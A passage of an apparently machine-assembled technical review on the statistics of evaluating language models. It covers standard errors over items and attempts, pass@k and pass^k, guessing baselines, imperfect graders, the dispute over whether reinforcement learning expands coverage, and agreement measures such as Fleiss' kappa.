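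### More items or more attempts

So far the errors have concerned a fixed set of items. Usually a benchmark is meant to show how a model would do on other tasks of the same kind, and then the choice of items adds an error of its own. If v is the variance of p between items, and the M items are independent draws from the wider set of tasks, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the mean success rate as

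variance = v / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (M · n)

The first term comes from differences between items and shrinks only with more items. The second comes from differences between attempts and shrinks with more items or more attempts. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026) derive the same split in *Beyond the Singular*.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with 20 simulated items whose values of p they drew evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 attempts at each item, the mean success rate was 0.4825 and its standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as independent items gave the same mean but a standard error of 0.025, which would narrow the 95% interval from 0.34–0.63 to 0.43–0.53.

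The table applies the formula to other designs with the same spread of p. (It gives 0.068 for the design in their example, because their particular draw of 20 items varied slightly more than expected.)

| Items | Attempts per item | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.112 | 0.091 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.065 | 0.009 |
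| 400 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

Going from 20 attempts per item to 100 barely reduces the error for new tasks. Using the original 400 attempts on 400 different items would cut it by almost two thirds. If trying a new item takes no more effort than repeating an old one, one attempt per item is always the best way to estimate the mean from a fixed number of attempts, though it can't measure consistency. Competition problems are in short supply, so Hariri and colleagues could add attempts but not items, and their credible intervals describe the 30 problems in each set. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on such a set, no number of attempts could bring the standard error for new problems below 5.3 percentage points.

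The variance of the observed shares c/n across items, divided by M, already includes both terms, so an evaluator can get the full error without estimating them separately. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses resampling instead. It draws whole tasks at random with replacement, keeps all 20 attempts for each task drawn, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times to see how much the average varies. Resampling single attempts as though they were unrelated would repeat the mistake of counting them as separate items.

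These uncertainty estimates assume that the tasks resemble independent draws. If several tasks share a template, or the benchmark's designers picked tasks that current models fail, the true uncertainty about success on other tasks is larger than estimated.

### Run-to-run noise in coding agents

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary between runs on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified. They combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably lower it.

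Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run of each agent, and differences of that size can arise with no change to the agent at all. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore calculated how many runs an evaluator needs. If s is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between two agents, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level requires

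runs per agent ≥ 2 · [(1.96 + 0.84) · s / Δ]²

| True difference | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The middle column uses the median standard deviation in their data. The smallest entries are optimistic because the formula assumes the evaluator knows s, and one run is not enough to estimate it.

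These figures cover only variation between runs on the same 500 repairs, so nine runs per agent can establish a two-point advantage on those repairs but not on software repairs in general. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the items on average in the agent program R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If attempts are independent, these published numbers imply that the choice of items adds a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. Going from one run to ten then lowers the total standard error for new repairs only from 2.1 points to 1.6.

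Comparisons between two agents are more precise when both attempt the same items. An item that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels when the evaluator takes the difference on each item and then averages. In one business scenario with 104 tasks, Milletarì and Kundu report success rates of 0.534 ± 0.033 for a model and 0.627 ± 0.035 for a version with further training. Treating the two rates as independent would give their difference of 0.093 a standard error of 0.048. They report 0.011, which is about what variation between attempts alone would produce. This figure therefore seems to leave out differences in how much each task improved, and the right standard error for new tasks probably lies between 0.011 and 0.048.

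### When more tasks do not help

For agents, the program around the model also adds variation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks to estimate how well the rankings would hold up under new conditions. Their reliability score is the share of variation in measured performance that comes from lasting differences rather than from the particular tasks and programs used. They calculate it on the log-odds scale, which suits results that are either right or wrong. The score was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and program, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves.

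The gap arises because some models suit some programs better than others. Let V be the variance between models and W the variance due to these particular matches. With unlimited tasks but only b programs, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

V / (V + W/b)

If W equals V and the benchmark uses two programs, the ceiling on reliability is 0.67. On the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues examined, where most benchmarks had two or three programs, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. An interval that accounts only for items and attempts can therefore be far too narrow for a claim about which model is better, even if it is right for the agent as tested.

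### A precise answer to another question

People who use pass@k or pass^k can accept all of this and still object that the mean doesn't measure what they care about. In the earlier example of an erratic model and a steady one, more attempts would make us more certain that the steady model has the higher mean, but a programmer with good tests and time for 20 attempts would still do better with the erratic model.

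The experiments in *Don't Pass@k* can't settle this disagreement, because their reference ranking orders models by average success rate. They show that pass@8 is a poor way to find out which model has the higher average, but few people use it for that. A fair test for users of pass@8 would compare each measure with the long-run ranking by pass@8. In the coin simulation, every measure eventually led to the same ranking, but real models can change places between measures, as they did on *Bank-World*.

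Bjarnason and colleagues want evaluators to report the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview has an average of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, and an interval around the average would not reveal either of the other two. Milletarì and Kundu also recommend reporting the measures together. In their data, further training raised a model's mean success rate but left its pass@20 almost unchanged.

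On this view, noise is a reason to estimate pass@k better. Evaluators can make several times k attempts at each task, or use statistical models that improve the estimate for each task with results from the others. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues take the second approach in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They use the results on all tasks to estimate how p is distributed, and combine that with the few attempts at each one. The accuracy of such estimates depends on how well the assumed form of the distribution matches the real one.

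Resampling whole items also works for pass@k and pass^k, and it sometimes gives usable intervals. For 100 items with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true pass^8 is 11.1%. With eight attempts per item, the fewest that allow an estimate, the standard error is 3.1 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 2.2 points, because differences between items limit the precision of pass^8 just as they limit that of the mean. Making eight attempts at each of about 200 similar items would give the same improvement.

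## Does a rare success show an ability?

A single success in 500 attempts at an item barely raises a model's mean success rate, but it makes the model's estimated pass@500 on that item 1. Researchers disagree about what such a success means. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat a problem as within a model's scope if any of many attempts solves it. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, object that when answers are short numbers, a model given enough attempts will eventually produce the right one without solving the problem. The grader may also have accepted a wrong attempt.

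A rare success can be strong evidence of ability if it is very unlikely to happen by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of typing a particular 20-token program at random is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so a model that writes a working program once in 1,000 attempts is doing far more than typing at random. But if the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would also succeed once in 1,000 attempts on average.

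### How far guessing can go

If each guess is right with probability g, a model that only guesses has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ.

| Possible answers | g | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 known values | 0.033 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Pass@10 is therefore almost useless on multiple-choice questions. The last row applies to the AIME competition, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model can do better than the figures in the table if it works out part of a problem and guesses among the remaining answers.

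The middle row matches a case that Dragoi and colleagues describe. The test set for one group of probability problems in the mathematics benchmark OMEGA has only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 1.

Guessing is much less of a problem for code. Yue and colleagues argue that a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and they use coding benchmarks to check their results in mathematics. This argument holds only if the tests reliably catch incorrect programs.

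### Graders that accept wrong answers

Suppose a model never succeeds, but the grader wrongly accepts each attempt with an independent probability of 0.02. The model's apparent pass@1 is only 0.02, but its apparent pass@20 is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 0.33, and its apparent pass@100 is 0.87.

As with false rejections and pass^k, the size of the effect depends on whether the errors recur on the same items. If the grader accepted every answer on one item in fifty and made no other mistakes, the score would be 0.02 for every k.

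Some plausible graders accept far more than 2% of failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* grades agents by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. In 67% of the 79,853 attempts that failed this check, the agent had changed some record, received no error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally. A grader that checked only for those signs would have accepted those attempts.

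### Why the curves of two models cross

The erratic model in the earlier example overtook the steady one without any guessing or grader errors. This can also happen when both models can solve every item. Suppose Model E solves three items with probabilities 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and Model F solves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25.

| k | pass@k, Model E | pass@k, Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.133 |
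| 5 | 0.668 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| 11 | 0.670 | 0.692 |
| 20 | 0.673 | 0.839 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.998 |

Model E is almost certain to solve its two easy items within five attempts. After that, its score can rise only through the third item, which it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Model F is unreliable on every item, but its success rate on each is higher than that. When k is large, nearly all of a model's remaining failures are on its hardest item, so the model with the higher success rate on its hardest item eventually scores higher.

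The crossing doesn't show that Model E is unable to solve the third item, only that it usually needs far more than 100 attempts.

Real models show the same pattern. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, compared coding models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite did much better on one attempt, but the base version overtook it as k grew. They found this on many models and benchmarks, though not all, and attributed it to less varied output after training.

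To see where rare successes come from, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose five ideas for each of 75 programming problems that it solved only some of the time, then write 25 programs from each idea. The success rate for a given idea tended towards either 0 or 100%. A model with a success probability of 0.02 on a problem may therefore find the right approach only one time in fifty but carry it out well when it does. Such a success is quite different from a lucky guess, and a user could make use of the model's ability by supplying the idea. When Wang and colleagues gave the model a description of a working solution, even one of about ten tokens, it solved significantly more problems.

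### The dispute over reinforcement learning

How to interpret rare successes matters most in a dispute about training reasoning models. A base model has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This clearly raises the mean success rate, but researchers dispute whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

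Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate experiment, training raised the mean success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

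They concluded that this kind of training doesn't teach fundamentally new reasoning. Training raised the success rate on many problems from low to near 100%, but it also increased the number of problems that the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model was also fairly likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

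The base model's more varied output explains part of its lead. Since pass@k at large k often benefits from a higher temperature, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

To check for guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind successes on problems that a model solved at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. The table shows how many of these problems had at least one success with sound reasoning.

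| Benchmark | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The AIME figure for the base model excludes a seventh problem because the model's reasoning skipped too many steps to judge. Most of these rare successes were genuine solutions. Removing the lucky ones would also lower the trained model's score slightly more than the base model's, so guessing doesn't explain the base model's lead on these problems. But the AIME sample is very small, and the check doesn't cover Minerva, where the 9-point gap appeared.

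By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn new ways of reasoning from a teacher that reinforcement learning had not produced.

### Counting only items above a set success share

Dragoi and colleagues accept that the curves cross but dispute what the crossing means. They propose Cover@τ, the share of items a model solves with probability at least τ. At τ = 0.5, Model E covers two of its three items and Model F covers none. At τ = 0.01, Model F covers all three and Model E still covers two.

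They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ · Cover@τ dτ

For a single item with success rate p, Cover@τ is 1 for thresholds up to p and 0 above it, so the integral runs only from 0 to p and equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging this over items gives pass@k. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, so the area under the Cover@τ curve is the mean success rate. At k = 100, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.03, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on how many items a model solves at least occasionally.

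Dragoi and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions they had trained by reinforcement learning. On OMEGA probability problems of a kind not in the training data, the original model led clearly on pass@k at large k and did similarly well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 0.01. At τ = 0.025 its Cover@τ score dropped sharply. The next table gives averages over five OMEGA tasks for the original model and for versions trained with GRPO, a standard method, and KL-Cov, a variant designed to keep the output varied.

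| | Mean success rate | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

These results show that the original model's wide coverage consisted largely of very rare successes, but not that those successes were guesses. A model that solves a problem by sound reasoning in 2% of attempts falls below a threshold of 2.5%, while one that guesses evenly among 30 known answers is right 3.3% of the time and passes. A threshold can exclude guessing only if it is higher than the rate at which guesses succeed. Such a threshold would also exclude rare solutions that are useful to anyone who can check them.

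According to Dragoi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent loss of ability after training is an artefact of pass@k. To address guessing, they propose CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct.

### What the model trains on

Later experiments suggest that the loss of coverage depends on which problems developers use for training. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, explain that GRPO scores each attempt relative to the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

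A problem's pass@8 is the chance that at least one attempt in a group of eight succeeds. It is 34% if the model solves the problem with probability 0.05, but only 0.8% if the probability is 0.001. Training therefore improves the model most on problems it already solves occasionally, which is the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how the difficulty of training problems affects a small reasoning model. They sorted mathematics problems by how many of eight attempts the model got right, then trained it on either easy problems (seven or eight right) or hard ones (none or one right). Training on the easy problems lowered pass@k at large k, while the hard ones raised it but took much longer to train on.

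To speed up training on hard problems, Li and colleagues added part of the solution to the question. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right with probability 0.01. It will find the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts, but with the first half supplied it will succeed about once in 100. The researchers first gave half of each solution and later a quarter. This training raised the model's mean success rate on AIME 2025, measured without hints, from 49.5% to 62.3%. Its pass@k at large k was at least as high as after training on hard problems alone.

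When Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with hints and then removed the hints from the training questions, pass@8 fell by 27 points for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. To remedy this, they learned an adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of a hint. It raised average pass@8 across several benchmarks by 2.6% and 2.2% for the two models. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) reports another training method that had the highest pass@1 of the methods compared and matched the best pass@128.

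These gains are evidence against treating the base model's coverage as a fixed ceiling. Yue and colleagues treat it that way when they use the model's pass@256 to judge how far training could still improve it. Milletarì and Kundu reject that use of pass@k. They write that it describes repeated attempts by the current model and neither predicts nor limits what the model can do after training.

### More frequent success, similar coverage

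Milletarì and Kundu's own comparison still fits the pattern that Yue and colleagues found. It uses 20 attempts at each of the 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Reinforcement learning raised the mean success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 51.7% to 60.8%, with gains in all five business areas. But at k = 5 and k = 20, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference in pass@k included zero. Random guessing probably doesn't explain the original model's high coverage on these tasks, because an agent has to leave a whole database in the correct state.

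The two models had similar coverage but solved partly different tasks. The original model failed all 20 attempts at 54 tasks. The trained model also failed every attempt at 35 of these, but solved the other 19 at least once. Since pass@20 barely changed, the trained model must also have failed every attempt at roughly as many tasks that the original had solved at least once. Some of this difference is probably chance, because a model that solves a task with probability p = 0.05 per attempt has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts.

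The choice of training tasks may explain why coverage hardly rose. The researchers trained the model on 187 separate tasks, leaving out any that the original model probably solved less than 8% of the time. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such hard tasks are the most likely to extend coverage. The comparison therefore does not show whether reinforcement learning on harder tasks would have increased pass@20.

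### What a user gets from an imperfect checker

Even a genuine success is of little use if the user can't tell it from the failures. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this by letting models retry HumanEval problems until a program passed the original tests, then grading that program on HumanEval+, which has many more tests. One program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

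Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, no number of attempts will let it match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt.

More attempts can also make results worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a correct program and subtracted points for a wrong one that passed the tests. With a penalty of four points, all four models tested scored best when limited to five attempts or fewer, even though the score did not penalize extra attempts. Models usually solved the easy problems within a few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, a wrong program was more likely to be the first to pass. The models are old, but the same trade-off arises whenever the chance of a correct attempt is small compared with the checker's error rate.

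Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for what the user gets. Let a be the probability that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and s the probability that the checker accepts an attempt at all. If the user makes N attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random, then for a single item

probability of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

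The bracketed term is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and a/s is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct. As N grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, so the user's success rate approaches a/s but cannot exceed it. The table applies the formula to 100 attempts with a checker that accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones.

| True success probability per attempt | Apparent pass@100 | True pass@100 | Chance of submitting a correct answer | Limit with unlimited attempts |
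|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.867 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.880 | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.634 | 0.319 | 0.336 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.847 | 0.847 |

The same checker is adequate for an item that the model solves once in ten attempts but nearly useless for one that the model solves once in 1,000, because more than 95% of the answers it accepts for the second item are wrong.

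Iyengar also found that a strong model's wrong programs pass tests more often than a weak model's. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because a weak model produces many more wrong programs. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, about 17% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and 15% of its wrong programs pass, about 4% of its passing programs are wrong.

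Without a test suite, users may turn to a majority vote, but its accuracy can again fall far short of coverage. Iyengar reports about 43% against 98% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MATH competition problems. Users may also have other models judge the answers, but judges often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a subset of those problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

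Adding judges can make the accepted answers less likely to be correct. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 40% of the wrong ones are persuasive. Each judge accepts a correct answer with probability 0.9, a persuasive wrong answer with probability 0.6, and any other wrong answer with probability 0.1. One judge then accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct. The majority of a very large panel accepts all the correct answers and all the persuasive wrong ones, so only 71% of the accepted answers are correct. Iyengar shows that this share falls whenever voting among judges increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

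### How to tell ability from luck

The most direct check is to read the rare successes. At k = 100 or more, the items that decide the score usually have only a few successes each, so an evaluator can read all of them, as Yue and colleagues did. An item counts as solved only if at least one success is sound. Evaluators should apply this rule to every model they compare, because removing lucky successes from only one model would bias the comparison.

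For code, evaluators can run stronger tests on the programs that passed the original ones. Stroebl and colleagues chose programs with the original tests and graded them with HumanEval+, which exposed errors the original tests had missed. Evaluators can also measure how often a grader accepts wrong work by giving it answers already known to be wrong.

A guessing baseline shows what score guessing alone would produce. The simplest version, reported beside pass@k, is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ, where g is the chance that a single guess is correct. Counting the successes on each item gives a sharper test. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing produces at least one success in 1,000 attempts on 63% of items, but five or more on only about 0.4%. Five successes on an item are therefore good evidence that the model is doing more than guessing uniformly, although about two items in a set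 of 500 would reach five by luck.

But models don't guess uniformly, and some numbers are more common answers than others. A better baseline is how often the model's answers to each item match the correct answers to other items of the same kind. If they match the item's own correct answer only about as often, the successes are probably luck.

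## Does agreement between attempts show that an answer is correct?

All the methods described so far for telling ability from luck require knowing the correct answer or having a way to test for it. Someone asking a model a new question may have neither, and can only compare the attempts with one another. Agreement doesn't prove the answer is correct, because all the attempts may contain the same mistake, but ten attempts that reach the same answer seem more trustworthy than ten that reach six different ones.

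### Measuring agreement

To measure unanimity, an evaluator needs a rule for when two responses count as the same. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures of it. TARr@N, the total agreement rate for raw responses, is the share of items on which all N attempts produce exactly the same text. TARa@N is the share on which the extracted answers match, so "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same.

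Attempts can agree on the answer but differ in wording. At temperature 0, GPT-4o made ten attempts at each of 250 questions about humorous edits of band and film names. It chose the same option all ten times on 95.2% of the questions, but it did not write the same text all ten times on any of them. Differences in wording matter to a programmer whose software reads the responses, but only the extracted answers are relevant for judging correctness.

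Unanimity treats one dissenting attempt in ten the same as complete disagreement. Two other measures are more gradual. If answer j occurs nⱼ times among the n attempts at an item, then

share of votes for the most frequent answer = (largest nⱼ) / n

pairwise agreement = Σⱼ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) uses pairwise agreement to measure how often a model translates the same software requirement into the same logical formula. In the earlier example of three models with the same average, the most frequent answer on each of Model B's items gets a 0.6 share of the votes, but pairwise agreement is 0.3.

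Unanimity tends to fall as the number of attempts grows, as pass^k does, so evaluators can't compare unanimity over three attempts with unanimity over ten.

With few attempts, the most frequent answer's share of the votes is on average higher than the probability of the most likely answer, because chance helps decide which answer gets the most votes. With a single attempt the share is always 1. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, give the example of four answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The most likely answer has a true share of 0.5, but the observed share averages 0.67 with two attempts and 0.54 with eight. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias, because its expected value is the sum of the squared probabilities, here 0.34, for any number of attempts above one.

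### Agreement beyond chance

A model that answers "yes" to almost every question will usually agree with itself, whatever the questions are. Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient that researchers first used for agreement between human raters, corrects for this. It compares agreement between attempts at the same item with the agreement one would expect between attempts picked at random from the whole benchmark. Let A be the average pairwise agreement and qⱼ the share of all attempts, across all items, that gave answer j. Then

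chance agreement E = Σⱼ qⱼ²

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 if attempts at the same item always agree, and about 0 if they agree no more often than attempts at different items do.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of ten yes-or-no items. It answers "yes" five times on four items and "no" five times on another four. On the last two items it splits four to one, once in favour of "yes" and once in favour of "no". All pairs match on the eight unanimous items, and six of the ten pairs match on each split item, so

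A = (8 × 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.92

Half of the 50 answers are "yes", so E = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and

κ = (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84

Suppose the correct answer to every item on another benchmark is "yes". The model answers "yes" five times on eight items and four times on the other two. Pairwise agreement is again 0.92. But 48 of the 50 answers are "yes", so E = 0.96² + 0.04² = 0.9232, and kappa falls slightly below zero.

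| | Answers evenly balanced | "Yes" dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.923 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The negative kappa on the second benchmark means that the model's answers hardly distinguish one item from another, which is unavoidable if nearly all the items have the same answer. It doesn't mean that the model is unreliable, since the model is right in 96% of its attempts there.

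Chatrath and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked pairs of clinicians to rate reports written by models. The clinicians rated most of the reports "sound", and Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient for two raters, understated how well they agreed. The researchers therefore reported another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was about 0.70. For two possible answers with shares q and 1 − q, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2q(1 − q), which shrinks as one answer comes to dominate.

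On competition mathematics problems, where each item has its own answer, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is almost the same as pairwise agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when the items share a small set of answers.

Kappa doesn't use the answer key. Reversing every entry in the balanced benchmark's key would leave kappa at 0.84, but a majority vote that had been right on all ten items would then be wrong on all ten.

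### Why agreement might be evidence

Wang and colleagues justified majority voting by arguing that mistakes tend to be spread across different answers, and the same argument supports trusting agreement. When mistakes do spread out this way, agreement is very strong evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that on 70% of four-option questions a model answers correctly with probability 0.9, and on the other 30% it picks an option at random. A single attempt is right about 70% of the time. Five attempts hardly ever agree on the questions where the model guesses, so when all five agree, the answer is right 99.8% of the time.

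But suppose the model instead gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.9 on the hard 30%, and the right answer otherwise. A single attempt is then right 66% of the time. Five attempts agree just as often on the hard questions as on the easy ones, and a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. The value of agreement as evidence of correctness therefore depends on whether the model tends to repeat the same wrong answer.

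Atil and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between TARa@10 and accuracy when the prompt included worked examples. This is limited evidence that agreement identifies correct answers, because the correlation compares whole tasks and models, and a model that is right on nearly every attempt must also give consistent answers. Testing whether agreement identifies correct answers requires comparing individual items.

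*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* measures how well agreement separates correct majority answers from wrong ones for the GPT-4.1 family. It reports the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct majority answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Among the answers with the highest agreement, between 42% and 83% were correct, depending on the model, prompt and benchmark.

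### Right every time or wrong every time

If every attempt at an item gives the same answer, that answer is either right or wrong. Unanimity therefore splits into two parts:

unanimity = pass^k + share of items on which all k attempts give the same wrong answer

Chatrath and colleagues use this split in *CliniCARE-Bench*, in which agents investigate a patient's records to answer a clinical question. They choose one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Five systems made three attempts at each of 148 cases.

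| System | Unanimous | Right three times | Same wrong verdict three times | Success rate on unanimous cases | Success rate on split cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% | 81% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.0% | 63.5% | 13.5% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.4% | 59.5% | 18.9% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 48.0% | 20.9% | 70% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.4% | 60.8% | 15.5% | 80% | 49% |

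The last two columns follow from the published rates. They show that unanimous verdicts were right far more often than the others, so agreement is useful for deciding which cases to check first. But between 18% and 30% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. A hospital that reviewed only the split cases would have missed between 20 and 31 wrong verdicts among the 148 cases. Deferring was the right verdict in an unusually large share of these cases, so the rates may differ on an ordinary mix.

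In Chatrath and colleagues' results, 48% to 64% of each system's wrong attempts came from cases where the system gave the same wrong verdict three times. They conclude that the systems' errors are mostly stable rather than random, so repeating a query will not reveal them. The figures support a weaker claim. Some of the repeated errors would probably have varied over more attempts, because a system that gives a certain wrong verdict with probability 0.8 will give it three times in a row about half the time.

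Atil and colleagues report how many items each model got right on all ten attempts, so their results allow the same split.

| Model and task | Same answer ten times | Right ten times | Same wrong answer ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, professional accounting | 91.1% | 48.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0% | 44.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are both old models. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer on every attempt much more often, but only 54% of its unanimous answers were correct, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. A model that often gives unanimous answers may therefore still get many of them wrong.

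### Lower temperature, more agreement

A user can raise agreement just by lowering the temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* reports how this affects the answers it labels "sure", meaning that at least nine of ten attempts match. The questions come from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge benchmark with four options per question.

| Model | Temperature | Questions labelled sure | Sure answers that were right | Mean success rate |
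|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.3 | 99% | 71% | 70.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 1.0 | 98% | 71% | 67.9% |

For Llama, raising the temperature made agreement rarer but more informative. Suppose a model chooses between two options and gives one of them a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1. It will choose that option at least nine times in about 5% of sets of ten attempts. At temperature 0.3, the option's probability rises to 0.79, and this happens in 36% of sets. The lower temperature makes a small preference look like confidence without giving the model any new information about the question.

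For Mixtral, the label was almost useless at low temperature because it applied to 99% of the questions, and the answers it marked as sure were hardly more accurate than Mixtral's answers overall. Across the three larger models and all temperatures tested, between 10% and 29% of questions had a sure but wrong answer.

The model was prompted to give the option's letter before any explanation, so attempts could differ only in which letter it picked first. Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to reach different answers.

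### Repeated errors in larger models

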